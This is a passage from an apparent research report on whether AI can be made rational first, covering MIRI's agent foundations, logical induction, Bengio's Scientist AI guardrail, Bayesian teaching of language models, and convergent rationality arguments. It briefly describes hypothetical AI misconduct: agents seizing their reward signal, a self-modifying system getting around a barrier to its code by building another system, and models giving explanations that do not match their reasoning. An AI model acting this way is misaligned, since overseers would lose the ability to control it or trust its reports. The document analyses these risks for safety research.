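Vervaeke's examples of the wind and the rule about kindness work best against programs whose authors write down facts and rules in advance. Nobody gives a large language model a rule for when wind matters. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model continues text well, which requires the model to weight the same words differently in different contexts. A trained model can draw the sailor's conclusion in a conversation about boats and the child's in one about kites. It does follow rules of arithmetic, much as a brain cell follows regular laws, but these are not rules about wind or kindness, so they do not start the regress Vervaeke describes.

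Vervaeke concedes part of this in Voices with Vervaeke, where he says that deep learning implements one of several dimensions of relevance realization, a balance between compressing information and keeping its details. He thinks the models get the rest from people, who have already written down what they find relevant, organized the internet by what they pay attention to, and rated the models' answers during training. He says that even a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output was tuned until human judges liked the result.

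Children also learn what matters largely from other people, so borrowing does not show that a system can't judge relevance itself. A better test is how the system does when it has nobody to borrow from. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark comes close to this. Its game-like environments have no instructions, so a player has to explore each one to find out its goal and which features matter. If a system does well on familiar tasks but fails at games like these, that supports Vervaeke's view that its sense of relevance is borrowed.

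If a model solved nearly all the games, that would count against Vervaeke, even if the model needed extra software to manage the information available to it as it played. One could see the need for this software as support for him, because deciding what to keep in view is part of relevance realization and engineers designed the software that helped with it. But the model and the software together would still be an algorithm that had learned to play unfamiliar games.

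Defenders of the large-world argument can answer that these games are still small worlds. Each game is a grid of coloured cells with a short list of permitted actions, and somebody designed it to have a solution. The player never has to decide whether to play, or notice an emergency outside the game. Developers who know the format can also train a system on similar games, so a high score might partly reflect practice. Even a perfect score would therefore not show how well the system could start a business or settle a family quarrel.

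This answer is fair, but the fixed grid and list of actions aren't enough to support it. Human eyes have a fixed set of receptors and human bodies have a limited number of muscles, yet people live in a large world. Defenders of this answer would need to name a task that requires relevance realization and that they expect algorithms to fail at. Jaeger and colleagues make this difficult when they say that algorithms cannot solve problems that their rules have not "precoded (explicitly or implicitly)". If whatever a network learns counts as implicitly precoded, no result could contradict this claim.

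The argument for making AI rational first would be stronger if it relied on goals. A model that wins every game still isn't playing for its own sake, and it loses nothing it needs if it fails. No benchmark score can refute this, because the claim is about what the system is, not what it can do. But for someone worried about capable systems acting on mistaken beliefs, what those systems can do is more urgent, and engineers can work on it without first creating artificial life.

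## Proposals for building reliable reasoning first

Vervaeke thinks that machines will become rational only if they care about truth, and that caring may require artificial life. Other researchers have tried to improve how AI systems reason without settling whether machines can care. Their proposals include a mathematical theory of ideal reasoning and several thousand practice conversations about booking flights.

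### A theory before the machine

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wanted a theory of reliable reasoning before anyone built a superintelligent system. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a research programme with six supporting papers, on subjects such as ideal decision making and self-improving agents. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued for the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

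Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing is not enough, because a capable system may find solutions that its designers never imagined. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. For a system that could do great damage, Soares and Fallenstein wanted designers to know exactly what problem it was meant to solve and why its methods would solve it. Theorists could start working out the problem immediately, but they could not explain why the methods would work until someone had a practical design.

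Soares and Fallenstein wanted a foundation for general intelligence modelled on the one for computer chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which lays out every possible continuation as a branching tree and works backwards from the ends. The tree is far too large for any computer to search completely, but it shows what the shortcuts in a real chess program are meant to approximate.

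They considered Legg and Hutter's measure insightful but incomplete. It treats the agent and its environment as separate, whereas a real machine is part of the world it reasons about. It also scores an agent by the rewards it observes, so a top-scoring agent would probably seize control of the reward signal. AIXI may be perfectly rational by its own standard, but that standard doesn't describe the problem a real machine faces.

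Decision theory has a similar gap. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Under standard causal reasoning, the agent should betray its copy, because neither player's choice can physically affect the other's. But two copies always choose alike, so both betray and both do worse than if they had cooperated. Soares and Fallenstein thought such reasoning might still be good enough to produce a smarter-than-human system. This matters to their argument because developers who pursue only capability may then never have to fix the defect.

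### Reasoning about logic and about successors

Two further gaps concern epistemic rationality. If a box contains a complex machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes, someone who doesn't know which machine is inside can express her uncertainty as a probability. Someone who has the full blueprint may also be uncertain, because she hasn't had time to work out what the machine will do. This is called logical uncertainty, and standard probability theory can't represent it.

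*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows why with an example like Savage's bet on a remote digit of π. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian, who holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' theorem, must then be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give φ a probability of about 10 percent, which breaks the rule.

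The other gap concerns how a system reasons about its successors. A system might become superintelligent by rewriting itself or building something smarter, and the outcome would then depend on how well the original system had reasoned about the new one. The original system can't calculate everything its successor will do, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter than it is. MIRI's researchers named this problem Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had emphasized how hard it is to predict a more intelligent agent.

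A system might instead trust its successor because the successor reasons the same way and the system considers its own reasoning sound. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A system that relies on formal proof therefore can't establish that a successor using the same rules is consistent, and adding a rule that permits the inference would make the system contradict itself. Soares and Fallenstein reported only partial solutions, in toy models.

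### What logical induction achieved

Garrabrant and colleagues made the programme's main advance two years later. They imagine a stock market in which each logical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices, so if it gives a statement a probability of 50 percent, anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can earn unlimited profits from it. A strategy is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

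Suppose the reasoner has not yet run a certain program, and gives a 70 percent probability to the claim that the program will output 0 and 70 percent to the claim that it will output 1. A trader can sell one share in each claim for a total of $1.40. At most one of the claims is true, so the trader will owe at most $1 and gain at least 40 cents. If the reasoner repeated this mistake with one program after another, the trader's profits would grow without limit. To meet the criterion, the reasoner has to learn to give such pairs of claims probabilities that add up to no more than about 1, even before it can run the programs.

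The same pressure produces sensible estimates for the digits of π. If the reasoner priced every claim that a late digit is a 7 at 50 cents, a trader who kept selling would earn an average of 40 cents a share. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, assuming no efficient method predicts the digits better.

Some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor refuted, so a trader's share in one might never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market paying only on proof would measure how likely a statement is to be provable. Garrabrant's framework instead uses every assignment of true and false to statements that is consistent with what a theorem prover has established so far, so even an unprovable statement can have a probability above zero.

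Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that any reasoner meeting it has many desirable properties. Its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. It learns to recognize patterns in mathematics before it can prove them, to know its own current beliefs, and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, without paradoxes of self-reference. Its trust in its future beliefs is relevant to the problem of successors, since a system's future self is one kind of successor.

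The algorithm is much less useful in practice. Its inventors say that it uses its resources inefficiently and that its good properties may take extremely long to appear. It also does not decide what to think about, which any working system must do. That decision is the subject of Russell and Subramanian's metalevel rationality.

### Why MIRI changed course

In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on making increasingly autonomous learning systems serve their operators' interests, and said the institute would spend about half its time on it. By 2024, MIRI had turned mainly to policy and public communication because it no longer expected technical alignment research to succeed in time.

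In a discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda* on LessWrong, an online forum, a reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. He thought the two had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The history of large language models partly supports him. Engineers built them by training networks on huge amounts of text, and a theorem about ideal logical traders doesn't establish whether such a network reasons well.

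But Soares and Fallenstein had also warned that systems built from poorly understood methods might become superintelligent before a theory was ready. AI has since become more capable without the theory they wanted. Their assessment of the problem has therefore held up better than their proposed solution, which needed more time than the rest of the field would allow.

### Prediction without goals

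*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a system, called Scientist AI, that understands the world but doesn't try to change it. In this report's terms, it would have epistemic rationality but no ends of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to pursue the idea.

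Scientist AI has two parts. The world model produces theories that could explain the available data. The inference machine uses these theories to answer questions and gives each answer as a probability. Both parts keep track of uncertainty, so the system does not have to rely on only the theory that currently looks best.

An invented example shows why this matters for safety. Suppose someone asks whether releasing a new chemical would cause serious harm. One theory, with a probability of 0.9, puts the chance of harm at 0.1 percent. Another, with a probability of 0.1, puts it at 30 percent. A system that relied on the likelier theory would report 0.1 percent, but averaging over both gives

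0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309

or about 3 percent. If people had set the acceptable risk at 1 percent, the first system would approve the release and the second would stop it.

Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to explain what people say instead of imitating it. A language model continuing a car salesman's pitch may assert that the car has never been in an accident. Scientist AI would treat the salesman's claim as evidence and estimate how likely an accident is, given that someone who wants to sell the car denies it.

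The Scientist AI proposal describes three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to speed up their research, and AI researchers could use it to develop superintelligence more safely. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk was too high.

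A forecast can influence events even if the forecaster has no goals. A confident prediction that a candidate will lose may discourage her supporters and help defeat her. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking Scientist AI what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. They would also keep its training objective independent of its interactions with the real world, so it can't improve its score by making events easier to predict.

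They claim that more computing power would make Scientist AI both safer and more accurate. They argue that its training problem has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data and the starting assumptions, and that more computing power brings the system closer to it. They contrast this with agents trained to maximize reward, whose optimal strategy can be to take control of the reward.

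This argument is reasonable, but it describes an ideal that no finite system reaches. A system might come very close to the correct probabilities on average and still be badly wrong about rare events, which a guardrail most needs to judge correctly. Correct answers can also be dangerous, since an excellent model of disease would help someone who wanted to start an epidemic.

### Whether a predictor stays a predictor

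In simple cases, a system can predict well without being an agent. A weather program can forecast rain without having the goal of making it rain. Bengio and colleagues extend this to science, arguing that a researcher can model agents without sharing their goals, and that a system can work out which experiment would best distinguish two theories without aiming to carry it out.

It is harder to prevent a predictor from becoming part of an agent. A user could ask which of 100 actions would be most likely to make him rich, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A few lines of code could automate this. The predictor would still have no goals, but the combined system would pursue wealth with all of the predictor's skill. So a developer who builds only the predictor can't guarantee that there will be no capable agents. The guardrail is important to the proposal partly because it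 could be useful even if other companies kept building agents.

Limited computing power raises a further difficulty. The system can't examine every theory, so it has to choose which ones to focus on, as a means to accurate prediction. This need not involve agency if the designers fix the search method in advance, but a system that learns to direct its own search has at least a narrow form of instrumental rationality. The main open question about the design is whether that would ever extend to seeking more data or computers in the outside world. The paper sets out a research plan, so its safety claims are arguments about a system that researchers have not yet fully built.

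### Wise machines

Bengio also co-wrote a proposal that accepts agents and tries to make them wiser. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems. These problems resist analysis, for example because the values at stake can't be put on one scale, the possible outcomes can't be listed, the situation keeps changing, or the calculation would take too long. Many of them are large worlds in Savage's sense.

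One proposal divides strategies into two levels. Object-level strategies offer a solution to the problem itself, and include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation might unfold, and formal methods such as a doctor's risk score. These strategies often disagree. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are opposite advice, but each is sometimes right. The second level is metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which has to decide between the conflicting strategies, look for missing information, and check whether a result makes sense.

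One of the article's examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She recognizes that her usual methods aren't working and turns to a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She considers whether anything unusual about this patient makes his advice less relevant, then accepts it. She knows the possible treatments, but she finds the right one through intellectual humility and a willingness to defer. Stanovich would assign much of this to the reflective mind.

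Johnson and colleagues expect wise metacognition to make AI more robust. A system that monitored its own strategies would notice when it treated similar cases differently, and it could look for gaps in its training data that had biased its answers. In an unfamiliar situation, it would lower its confidence and seek more information instead of inventing an answer. They also expect such a system to explain its decisions better and to cooperate more easily, because cooperation requires judging what other people know and whether to believe them.

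They argue that most present safety risks come from systems that simply fail, such as an incompetent surgical robot, and that a system that can assess its own limits can anticipate some of these failures. For more powerful systems, they are sceptical of trying to install the right values, since people disagree about values and today's values may be mistaken. They would rather give a system good strategies, such as a bias towards doing nothing when an action might cause harm by any of several conflicting human standards. Institutions would then restrain AI systems much as laws and markets restrain people.

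The first part is convincing, but the second depends on what wisdom includes. A swindler also benefits from knowing the limits of his knowledge and seeing things from his victim's perspective. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that most theories of human wisdom include concern for others as well as metacognition. They suggest that prioritizing the common good may often serve a person's own interests, for instance when she deals with the same partners repeatedly or has a reputation to protect. That possibility gives little assurance about a system so powerful that it needs neither partners nor a reputation.

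### Training wisdom

Training metacognition is also difficult. Developers usually reward a model for its output, which may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. The model could learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without learning how that person reaches them. Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model first to recognize when a strategy such as humility is appropriate and then to carry it out. Alternatively, developers could ask the model for both a strategy and an answer, and reward it only if both are right.

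Neither method guarantees that a model used the strategy it reports. The article cites evidence that models sometimes invent explanations that do not match their underlying reasoning. A model trained this way might write "I may be wrong about this" at the right moments and then proceed as before. An evaluator could check for this by planting an error in the model's input and seeing whether the model looks for it after expressing doubt.

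Johnson and colleagues also consider the possibility that the design of language models prevents them from learning metacognition, however much they are trained. A language model produces text one piece at a time, basing each piece on the text so far. The researchers doubt that this process supports the planning and reflection that metacognition needs, although they note that models show some of both. Possible changes include checkpoints at which a system must assess its own confidence, separate modules that audit its reasoning, and debates between independently trained systems. The researchers' case for wise AI rests mostly on an analogy with people, so experiments with such changes will matter more than further argument.

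### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

A more modest approach is to train one rational habit and measure the result. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) chose the habit of revising beliefs as evidence arrives.

In their main task, a language model recommends flights to a simulated customer over five rounds. There are 624 possible customers, each with fixed preferences that they don't reveal. Each round offers three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After each recommendation, the model learns which flight the customer wanted. The researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights after each round.

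Because the number of possible customers is small, a conventional program can calculate the ideal response. This program, the Bayesian Assistant, starts by considering all 624 equally likely. After each choice, it applies Bayes' theorem:

P(preferences given choice) ∝ P(choice given preferences) × P(preferences)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In a simplified version, each customer wants either the cheapest, the fastest or the latest flight. One customer picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the latest, but not the fastest. The assistant rules out a preference for the fastest flight and gives the other two preferences a probability of 1/2 each. It waits for further evidence before deciding between them.

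The original language models barely learned from the customers' choices. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without further training often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. Qiu and colleagues then trained three models further in two ways. Oracle teaching used example conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. Bayesian teaching used conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant made its best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Each method used ten conversations for each of the 624 customers.

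The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after the first and the fifth round. Guessing at random would give 33 percent.

| Model | Original | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

The Bayesian Assistant went from 58 to 81 percent. Human participants, who dealt with only 48 of the customers, went from 39 to 47 percent.

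Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses works better than training on correct answers, probably because the guesses depend only on information that the model also has. The model can therefore learn how each guess follows from the evidence. Nobody could have worked out the correct answer in the first round, when the customer had revealed nothing, so training on it trains the model to give an answer it can't infer.

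### Transfer to other tasks

A model might have learned about flights without learning to reason about evidence, so Qiu and colleagues tested the same models, without further training, on hotel recommendations and on shopping for real products. The figures are the percentages correct in the final round for the original, oracle-taught and Bayesian-taught versions.

| Model | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
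| Gemma 2 9B | 37, 53, 66 | 54, 61, 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41, 56, 65 | 59, 63, 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36, 48, 59 | 43, 66, 69 |

The shopping result is more interesting because nobody can easily write a Bayesian Assistant for shopping, where the possible preferences are too numerous and too hard to specify. Models trained to imitate a Bayesian Assistant on a simpler task still improved at shopping. Models trained directly on shopping did better, so the transfer was incomplete. Both new tasks also require the model to infer a customer's preferences from choices, so the results don't show that it would reason better about a medical diagnosis or its own plans.

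Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as customers. The original models did well with them from the start, probably because most people have predictable tastes, but didn't improve over the rounds. The Bayesian-taught models improved and outperformed the Bayesian Assistant. People's choices did not always match their stated preferences, and the language models handled this inconsistency better than the Bayesian Assistant's exact calculation did.

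An earlier experiment aimed at coherence instead of accuracy. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small language models on artificial texts and then on texts the models had generated. The models' degrees of belief gradually came to follow the laws of probability and logic. However, a model that trains on its own output receives no new information about the world.

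### Whether the taught models reason or imitate

A model can make good recommendations without reasoning as the Bayesian Assistant does. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly Gemma. The Bayesian-taught version made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the oracle-taught version. Its mistakes were also more sensible, since it tended to favour the assistant's second choice over its third.

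The researchers then used probes, which are simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. With them, the researchers could recover estimates of the customer's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions, more accurately from the Bayesian-taught one. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the internal activity to represent a different belief about the customer and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, it should.

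The Bayesian-taught model responded correctly in 77 percent of cases, with the two kinds of case weighted equally. The oracle-taught model did so in 52 percent, which is close to chance. A random alteration of the same size had almost no effect on the recommendations, so the Bayesian-taught model was responding to the belief and not just to the disturbance.

In a further test, the researchers used a conventional program to calculate the best recommendation from the beliefs they had read from each model. This raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant by nine percentage points for the oracle-taught model, but by only two for the Bayesian-taught model. The Bayesian-taught model was therefore already making nearly full use of the beliefs the probes could find, and most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian-taught model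 is still not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. Their evidence comes from one kind of task and from models with fewer than ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether much larger models, or models trained to reason in words, would benefit similarly.

### Whether reasoning can come first

Bayesian teaching reverses the order that "rational first" suggests. The models had already learned language and much about the world before anyone taught them to update their beliefs, and they almost certainly needed that knowledge to learn from conversations about flights.

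Reasoning and capability are also mixed together in the earlier training. *Everything Is Prediction* describes ordinary language-model training as a form of Bayesian prediction, in which a model infers from the text so far what kind of text it is reading and uses that to predict the next word. The match is imperfect because real models' predictions can depend on the order in which they see a set of examples, even when the order should not matter. But if the description is roughly right, training a model to predict text better always trains some ability to use evidence, along with grammar, chemistry and programming. Developers have no separate stage of training in which to perfect the reasoning before adding the knowledge.

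The comparison of the two teaching methods shows that a developer can make a system more capable without making it reason much better. Oracle teaching raised Gemma's final score from 37 to 61 percent, but the model's recommendations hardly depended on the beliefs that the researchers altered. The experiments give no example of much better reasoning without much better performance, because the method that improved reasoning most also improved performance most.

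It is difficult to improve a model's reasoning without also increasing its capability. According to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, training on artificial logic problems can also improve a model's performance in mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that their theories might help people design intelligent systems in general, but argued that the work was still worthwhile because it would help the builders of safe systems much more. That may be true of a theory of trustworthy successors, which a careless developer could do without, but it is less plausible for belief updating, which any company would want in a product.

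The objection that improving reasoning speeds up capability is not decisive if companies would soon have made the same improvement anyway, because the speedup then does little harm and more reliable reasoning is a real benefit. The objection is more serious if better reasoning removes the last obstacle to a dangerous use. For instance, an agent that loses track of its plan after an hour can't run a week-long cyberattack, but training it to notice and correct its errors might be enough to let it do so.

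Developers have more control over the order of events after training than during it. Even if they trained a system's reasoning and its other abilities together, they can withhold internet access, money or the freedom to act without approval until the system passes tests of its reasoning. This version of "rational first" requires tests that a system can't pass by imitation, and a developer willing to delay a profitable product when the system fails them. Developers can take this approach without a finished theory or a machine without goals.

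## Arguments that capable AI will become rational by itself

Developers would not need to make AI rational first if it became rational anyway as it grew more capable. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, David Krueger calls this expectation the convergent rationality thesis and traces it to Omohundro (2008), a paper on self-improving AI with a section headed "AIs will want to be rational".

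Krueger illustrates the thesis with a program that learns to label data as accurately as possible. If the data are photographs and some are too blurred for anyone to label with certainty, better predictions alone can't bring the program to 100 percent. But if someone replaced the test photographs with pictures of cats, the program could score perfectly by always answering "cat". An agent that cared about accuracy and chose its actions for their consequences would try to get the photographs replaced. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't try this, even when they have the opportunity. Under a strong version of the thesis, they would start to, given enough capacity and enough pressure to improve.

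### Three claims under one name

Krueger warns in the comments on *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* that he is not introducing a single thesis and that nobody has yet separated the versions. The term covers at least three claims. The first is that capable systems become more coherent, so that their preferences, beliefs and choices fit together. The second is that they become more goal-directed, choosing actions for their effects on the world. The third is that they get better at reaching whatever goals they have.

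A system can have one of these properties without the others. A program that recommends the same restaurant to everybody is consistent but has no goal. Google Maps, an example from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, finds good routes without trying to get anyone to their destination. Krueger's example is "grey goo", a hypothetical substance that turns any matter into copies of itself. It would have no model of the world and make no plans, but if it doubled every minute, one gram would outweigh the Earth in just over an hour and a half.

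Shah takes "rational" in Krueger's post to mean goal-directed. Krueger considers goal-directedness only part of rationality, because an agent might pursue a goal hard while considering too few hypotheses about the world. For example, a trading program might try everything to make money but be unable to represent the possibility that a bank will fail. Under the thesis, such a program would tend to widen the range of hypotheses it considers, given enough computing power and experience.

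### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The case for coherence usually starts from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem has four axioms about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each.

| Axiom | Requirement | A preference that violates it |
|---|---|---|
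| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | Someone can't rank a career in music against one in law, and a slightly higher salary in either doesn't settle it |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea |
| Independence | If X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, when the rest of the lottery is the same | Someone prefers the train to the bus, but prefers a coin toss between bus and walking to one between train and walking |
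| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse | Someone would refuse an extra dollar if it came with any risk of death, however small |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can represent the agent as maximizing expected utility. For example, suppose someone prefers the theatre to the cinema and the cinema to staying at home. We can assign the theatre a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a certain trip to the cinema and a 70 percent chance of the theatre (otherwise staying at home), the cinema has a utility of 0.7. She should then prefer the cinema to an even chance of theatre or home, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

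The theorem is conditional on its axioms. It doesn't show that any person or machine satisfies them, or that violating them carries a penalty. Using it to predict the behaviour of advanced AI requires a separate reason to expect AI systems to satisfy the axioms.

### The exploitation argument

The usual reason is that violating them is expensive. The argument has two premises:

1. Unless one can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to give up things it values for nothing.
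2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not give up things they value for nothing.

If both are true, sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as expected utility maximizers. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, one of the best-known presentations of this reasoning, opens by asking why a machine would care which formalism is popular with academics. According to the exploitation argument, a machine with any goal has a reason not to waste its resources, whichever formalism academics prefer.

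Circular preferences are the simplest case. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any of these for one it prefers. It starts with A and $10.

| Trade | Why the agent accepts | What it has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | It prefers C to A | C and 9 units |
| C for B | It prefers B to C | B and 8 units |
| B for A | It prefers A to B | A and 7 units |

The agent has lost 3 units and is back where it began, so a trader could repeat the cycle until the agent ran out of money. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets out to defend every axiom of expected utility theory with arguments of this kind.

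*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and energy even if no one exploits these preferences. Other agents make the problem worse, because they can profit by looking for such weaknesses. Omohundro argues that competition in markets and natural selection therefore push agents towards rationality.

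### The self-modification argument

Markets and evolution only remove weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting. Omohundro argues that an AI system able to rewrite itself would also remove weaknesses that no one has exploited yet. A change that makes its algorithms more efficient improves its performance for the rest of its existence, so whatever its goal is, it has a strong reason to examine and improve its own design. Each weakness it finds is a possible loss by its own standards, so it will remove them all, provided that doing so is "not too expensive in terms of resources". Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) similarly describes any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for self-improvement.

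Omohundro doesn't think designers could prevent this by denying a system access to its own code. If the change served its goals, the system would try to get around the barrier, for instance by building a second system to do the computations it couldn't do itself.

*Why will an AGI be rational?* applies the argument to inconsistency over time. Consider an agent that divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days it has to wait. It values $100 today at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 55, so it takes the $100. But it values $100 in 30 days at about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days at about 3.4, so it prefers to wait for the $110. It can predict that on the thirtieth day it will change its mind and take the smaller sum. If it can rewrite itself, it has a reason to remove this impatience before then.

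False beliefs can disappear in a similar way. A commenter on Krueger's post imagines an agent that is rational except that its programmers have made it so certain 51 is prime that no evidence can change its mind. If it builds a successor, it has no reason to build in the same certainty, because it expects any intelligent agent to work out for itself that 51 is prime. The successor will then find that 51 is 3 × 17, so it is not prime.

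The same commenter points out that this process can also change preferences. Suppose an agent wants to make paper clips but also hates the thought of anyone printing a certain meaningless string of characters. Others can threaten to print the string if the agent's successor shares this aversion, but they have little reason to print it if the successor doesn't care. The agent's dislike of the string is therefore a reason to build a successor without that dislike, so rewriting may remove more than what an outsider would call errors.

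### The training argument

Present-day systems become more capable mainly because developers train them, not because they rewrite themselves. The best argument Krueger knows for a version of the thesis concerns this kind of training. It assumes that developers will train systems on increasingly complex tasks, that the simplest way to do well at a sufficiently complex task is to run a process that pursues a goal, and that training tends to find simple solutions. If these assumptions hold, training may produce a planner inside a network that nobody designed to plan. AI safety researchers call such a planner an inner optimizer.

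Planning can be simpler than storing the right action for every situation. In a town with 30 junctions, a delivery robot could store the best next turn for each of the 870 combinations of location and destination. If any of 20 streets may be closed, there are 2²⁰ combinations of closures, and the table needs about 912 million entries. A short program that searches a map for an open route can handle all these cases. Training that favours compact solutions is therefore more likely to produce something like the search program.

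This example supports only part of the conclusion. A robot that plans its route has a goal in a narrow sense. It need not have consistent preferences about anything except deliveries, let alone try to stop the council from closing streets. A harder task might require broader planning, but how much broader is an empirical question.

Some evidence suggests that training can overcome limits in a system's design. Commenters on *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* recall that OpenAI trained a simulated robot whose control program had no memory. Its developers believed that it sometimes stored information in its arms. Krueger cites such cases to show that agents can extend their abilities by using their surroundings, without rewriting themselves. But he also observes that developers can choose how rational to make a system, for instance by having it consider only immediate rewards or by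 giving it a flawed model of its environment.

Shah expects goal-directed AI for a different reason. People want very capable machines to achieve things for them, and the method they know is to build goal-directed systems. Krueger agrees that this incentive is important and even considers it a larger source of risk than convergent rationality. But Shah is predicting what people will choose to build, so the argument doesn't show that AI will become rational without anyone intending it.

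### Whether any behaviour is incoherent

Shah broadly accepts that advanced AI will be goal-directed but denies that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the reason. He calls the theorem "vacuous in this setting", because one can describe any behaviour as maximizing some utility function, so predicting that an AI system will maximize one rules out no behaviour. The agent that paid 3 units to end up with A again may enjoy trading. The driver who keeps circling between Memphis, Chicago and New York may like the road. If nothing else works, one can assign a utility of 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else.

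One reply is to count only fairly simple utility functions, or only those that concern outcomes such as money and territory. Krueger thinks that researchers can in practice identify goal-directed agents and estimate their biases. This is plausible. For example, if a chess program gives up a bishop whenever doing so wins the game, observers can dismiss the theory that moving bishops is a goal in itself for the program.

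The simplicity of an agent's utility function is a poor measure of its rationality. In the comments on *Why will an AGI be rational?*, its author suggested that an agent is more rational the simpler the utility function that explains its actions. A reader had already pointed out that, if rationality is consistency with a single purpose, a machine that only makes paper clips is more rational than one that also tries to keep people alive. Restricting utility functions also makes predictions depend mostly on what we assume an AI system cares about. For example, if we assume that it cares about money, we can infer that it will avoid a series of trades that leaves it with the same goods and less money.

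### Incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes the premise that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid pointless losses. He finds that none of the theorems AI safety writers cite proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments show that a bettor with inconsistent probabilities can accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley thinks the mistaken claim originated in Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), which he criticizes for ignoring completeness and continuity.

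Completeness is the weak point. Thornley argues that there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be undecided if the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness rules out such gaps, so Thornley rejects the common assumption that it holds automatically because an agent offered two things has to choose one.

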